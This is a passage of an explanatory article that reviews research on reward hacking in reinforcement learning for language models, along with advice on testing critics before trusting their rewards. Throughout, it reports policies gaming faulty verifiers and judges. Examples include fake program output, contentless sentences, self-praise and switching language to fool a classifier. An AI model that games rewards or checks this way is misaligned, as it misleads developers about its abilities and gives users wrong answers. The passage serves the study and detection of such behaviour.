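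A positive J doesn't guarantee a good result, even when the errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed time. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds for essays or medical advice.

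### What one accepted word can do

The "python" example comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check every answer exactly. They added one known fault at a time to the verifier and tracked both its verdicts and the true accuracy. With a correct verifier, the accuracy of their two small models rose from about 20% to about 90%.

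A verifier that accepted anything containing "Certainly" did much less damage than the "python" one. Accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy learned to open with the word but kept solving problems much as before. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output, so the reward reinforced a whole way of answering that gave wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a feature, which is how far outputs containing it do better or worse than the group average when a correct verifier scores them. They tested many three-token phrases and found a pattern:

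| Feature in the policy's early outputs | Tends to come with right answers | Tends to come with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The feature spreads and accuracy stalls | The feature dies out and does little harm |

Accuracy stalls once nearly every answer contains the accepted feature, because all the answers to a question then get the same reward and training can no longer favour the right ones.

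The verifier's error rate before training doesn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy stalled. In another, it accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The second verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet training went worse, probably because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate every time.

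False alarms were much less harmful. The team tested a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers. Both models went on to learn arithmetic. J was close to zero at the start, so a forecast based on it would have been too pessimistic.

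Training that would have stalled mostly recovered when a correct verifier replaced the faulty one at every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier accepted and only learned to combine it with a right answer.

Egashira and colleagues planted these faults, but policies also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same two-word opening phrase, because the judge approved it. In another study, researchers trained a policy on mathematics ten times against the same kind of judge, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The same judge can therefore look safe or useless, depending on which outputs a policy tries.

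Static accuracy still helps predict whether a judge will improve a policy in training. In one study in the survey, judges at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Static accuracy is less useful for choosing between decent critics. A verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program at marking mathematics, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than using the program. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that model-based verifiers beat rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but were easier for a policy to exploit.

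### Do critics reward form over valid reasoning?

Gupta and Joshi write that step-by-step verifiers reward surface form over logical validity. They support this with one figure from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Reward Under Attack* reports that 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after its answers were rephrased. That figure concerns competition mathematics.

A *process reward model* is a verifier that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, Skywork-1.5B. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%.

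To find out what earned the reward, the team reworded solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the rewording should not have affected the reward.

| Solutions scored | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

The gain from training was 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of it, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as stylistic. The other 57% survived the rewording but added almost no right answers, so it is not evidence of better reasoning, and the verifier was wrong about most of it too.

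The problems were also far too hard for the policy, so it produced few right answers to reward, and training mostly reinforced whatever made wrong answers score well. A stronger policy trained on easier problems might have learned some mathematics as well.

Earlier static tests in the same paper had suggested that style was not the problem. When the team reworded solutions, scores from two larger verifiers nearly always changed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifiers were less reliable about logic. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but by only 0.15 with Skywork-7B. The static tests used a larger Skywork model than the training run, so the two results on style don't strictly conflict. Together they fit the idea that a critic can ignore ordinary differences in wording and still reward some unusual wording that a policy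 has to search for.

The Qwen verifier failed in a different way. It scored each solution by its worst step, so a solution with no mathematics had no bad steps to lower its score. The policy learned to answer every problem with the same introductory sentence. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The team had earlier tried to fool this verifier by searching for strings of tokens that would raise its scores, and had failed. A critic can therefore withstand a deliberate attack and still fail in training.

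The evidence about form is more limited outside mathematics. *HARVE* (2026) reports a static test in which eight open reward models chose between a good answer and one built to exploit weaknesses in scoring. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the alteration consisted of removing hedges, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. Similarly, the AI reviewers in Vasu and colleagues' study gave a paper a lower score when its claims were heavily hedged.

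These results support a narrower claim than the one in the survey. Critics sometimes reward form over validity, but the form varies from one critic to another. It can be elaborate mathematics, a confident tone or a sentence with no content. Fluency alone isn't enough for a high score, since many critics give fluent wrong answers low scores. Training against a given critic produces whichever form that critic overrates.

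### How soon a policy finds a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a single known bias to a rubric judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the output has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

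A second judge detects the feature. The program records both parts of the score, so the researchers can see when the total rises but the ordinary score does not. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the two scores was large and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two sets of tasks. Exploitation began at these steps:

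| Feature the judge favours | Instruction following | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| A particular format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

The policy never exploited blessing phrases when following general instructions, and it never exploited the format when giving health advice. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them, and that longer training might have changed this.

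The features that spread fastest were those that good answers already shared. In the first 60 steps, the odds that an output contained the favoured words or blessings were about the same for good and poor answers. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy took far longer to exploit it. On both sets of tasks, the lower the ratio of the odds in good answers to those in poor ones, the later the policy began to exploit the feature. This pattern rests on only six data points, but it is plausible that the ordinary score was already reinforcing some features and discouraging others.

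Most features spread quickly once exploitation began, but the format did not. Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time when explicitly asked for it, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A more capable policy might therefore exploit such a bias faster.

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bias towards self-praise. This damage might not show up on a general benchmark such as Arena-Hard. When the model was trained on instruction following with the same bias, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model judging Arena-Hard may reward some of the same features.

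The team also built an auditing agent to find exploitation in training records. The agent has access to the requests, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not to the added bias. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a feature that may be earning extra reward, counts how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread.

The agent flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. The best version's estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of one run in which the feature had spread gradually. General coding agents also flagged all six runs, but their estimates were less accurate. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. Comparing outputs over time therefore seems to matter more than examining each one closely.

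Every run in the comparison contained real exploitation, so the agent's rate of false alarms on healthy runs is unknown. The injected biases were simple, and each run had only one. A policy that gradually learned to invent more plausible medical facts would be much harder to detect than one that praised itself. The "ordinary" score came from another model, Qwen3.5-27B, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

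### How to test a critic before trusting its reward

A critic that will supply a reward needs testing on outputs from the policy it will train, both at the start and at the end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false acceptances and false alarms separately at both points, or J with a confidence interval. J should be reported with the two rates, because a policy can gain the most reward by repeating errors that the critic accepts.

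This doesn't require an enormous sample. Suppose experts mark outputs without seeing the critic's verdicts or knowing which stage of training each output came from, until they have 100 right ones and 100 wrong ones. If the critic accepted 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, J would be 0.6, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.055

The 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. If the same exercise at the end of training gave a J of 0.3, the developer could be confident that the critic had become less informative about this policy.

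The test also needs to run long enough and more than once. Liu and colleagues' policies took hundreds of steps to learn their trick, and a judge that ruins half of all runs will look fine in a single run half the time. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a comparison run with random rewards, because some models improve whatever the reward. In one study they cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, although other model families gained little or got worse. Without the comparison run, a developer could credit a useless critic with most of the improvement.

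The other essential part is a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the critic or on a similar model. Where there is an answer key, the developer can keep some questions out of training and check the model's answers to them against the key. For essays, stories and advice, people have to read a sample. Liu and colleagues found their policies' trick this way, after two strong judges had missed it. If only 5% of the outputs had used the trick, a random sample of 100 would still have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. Reading alone isn't enough to catch subtler errors, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer. The reader has to be an expert or look up the correct dose, and needs more than the three minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators.
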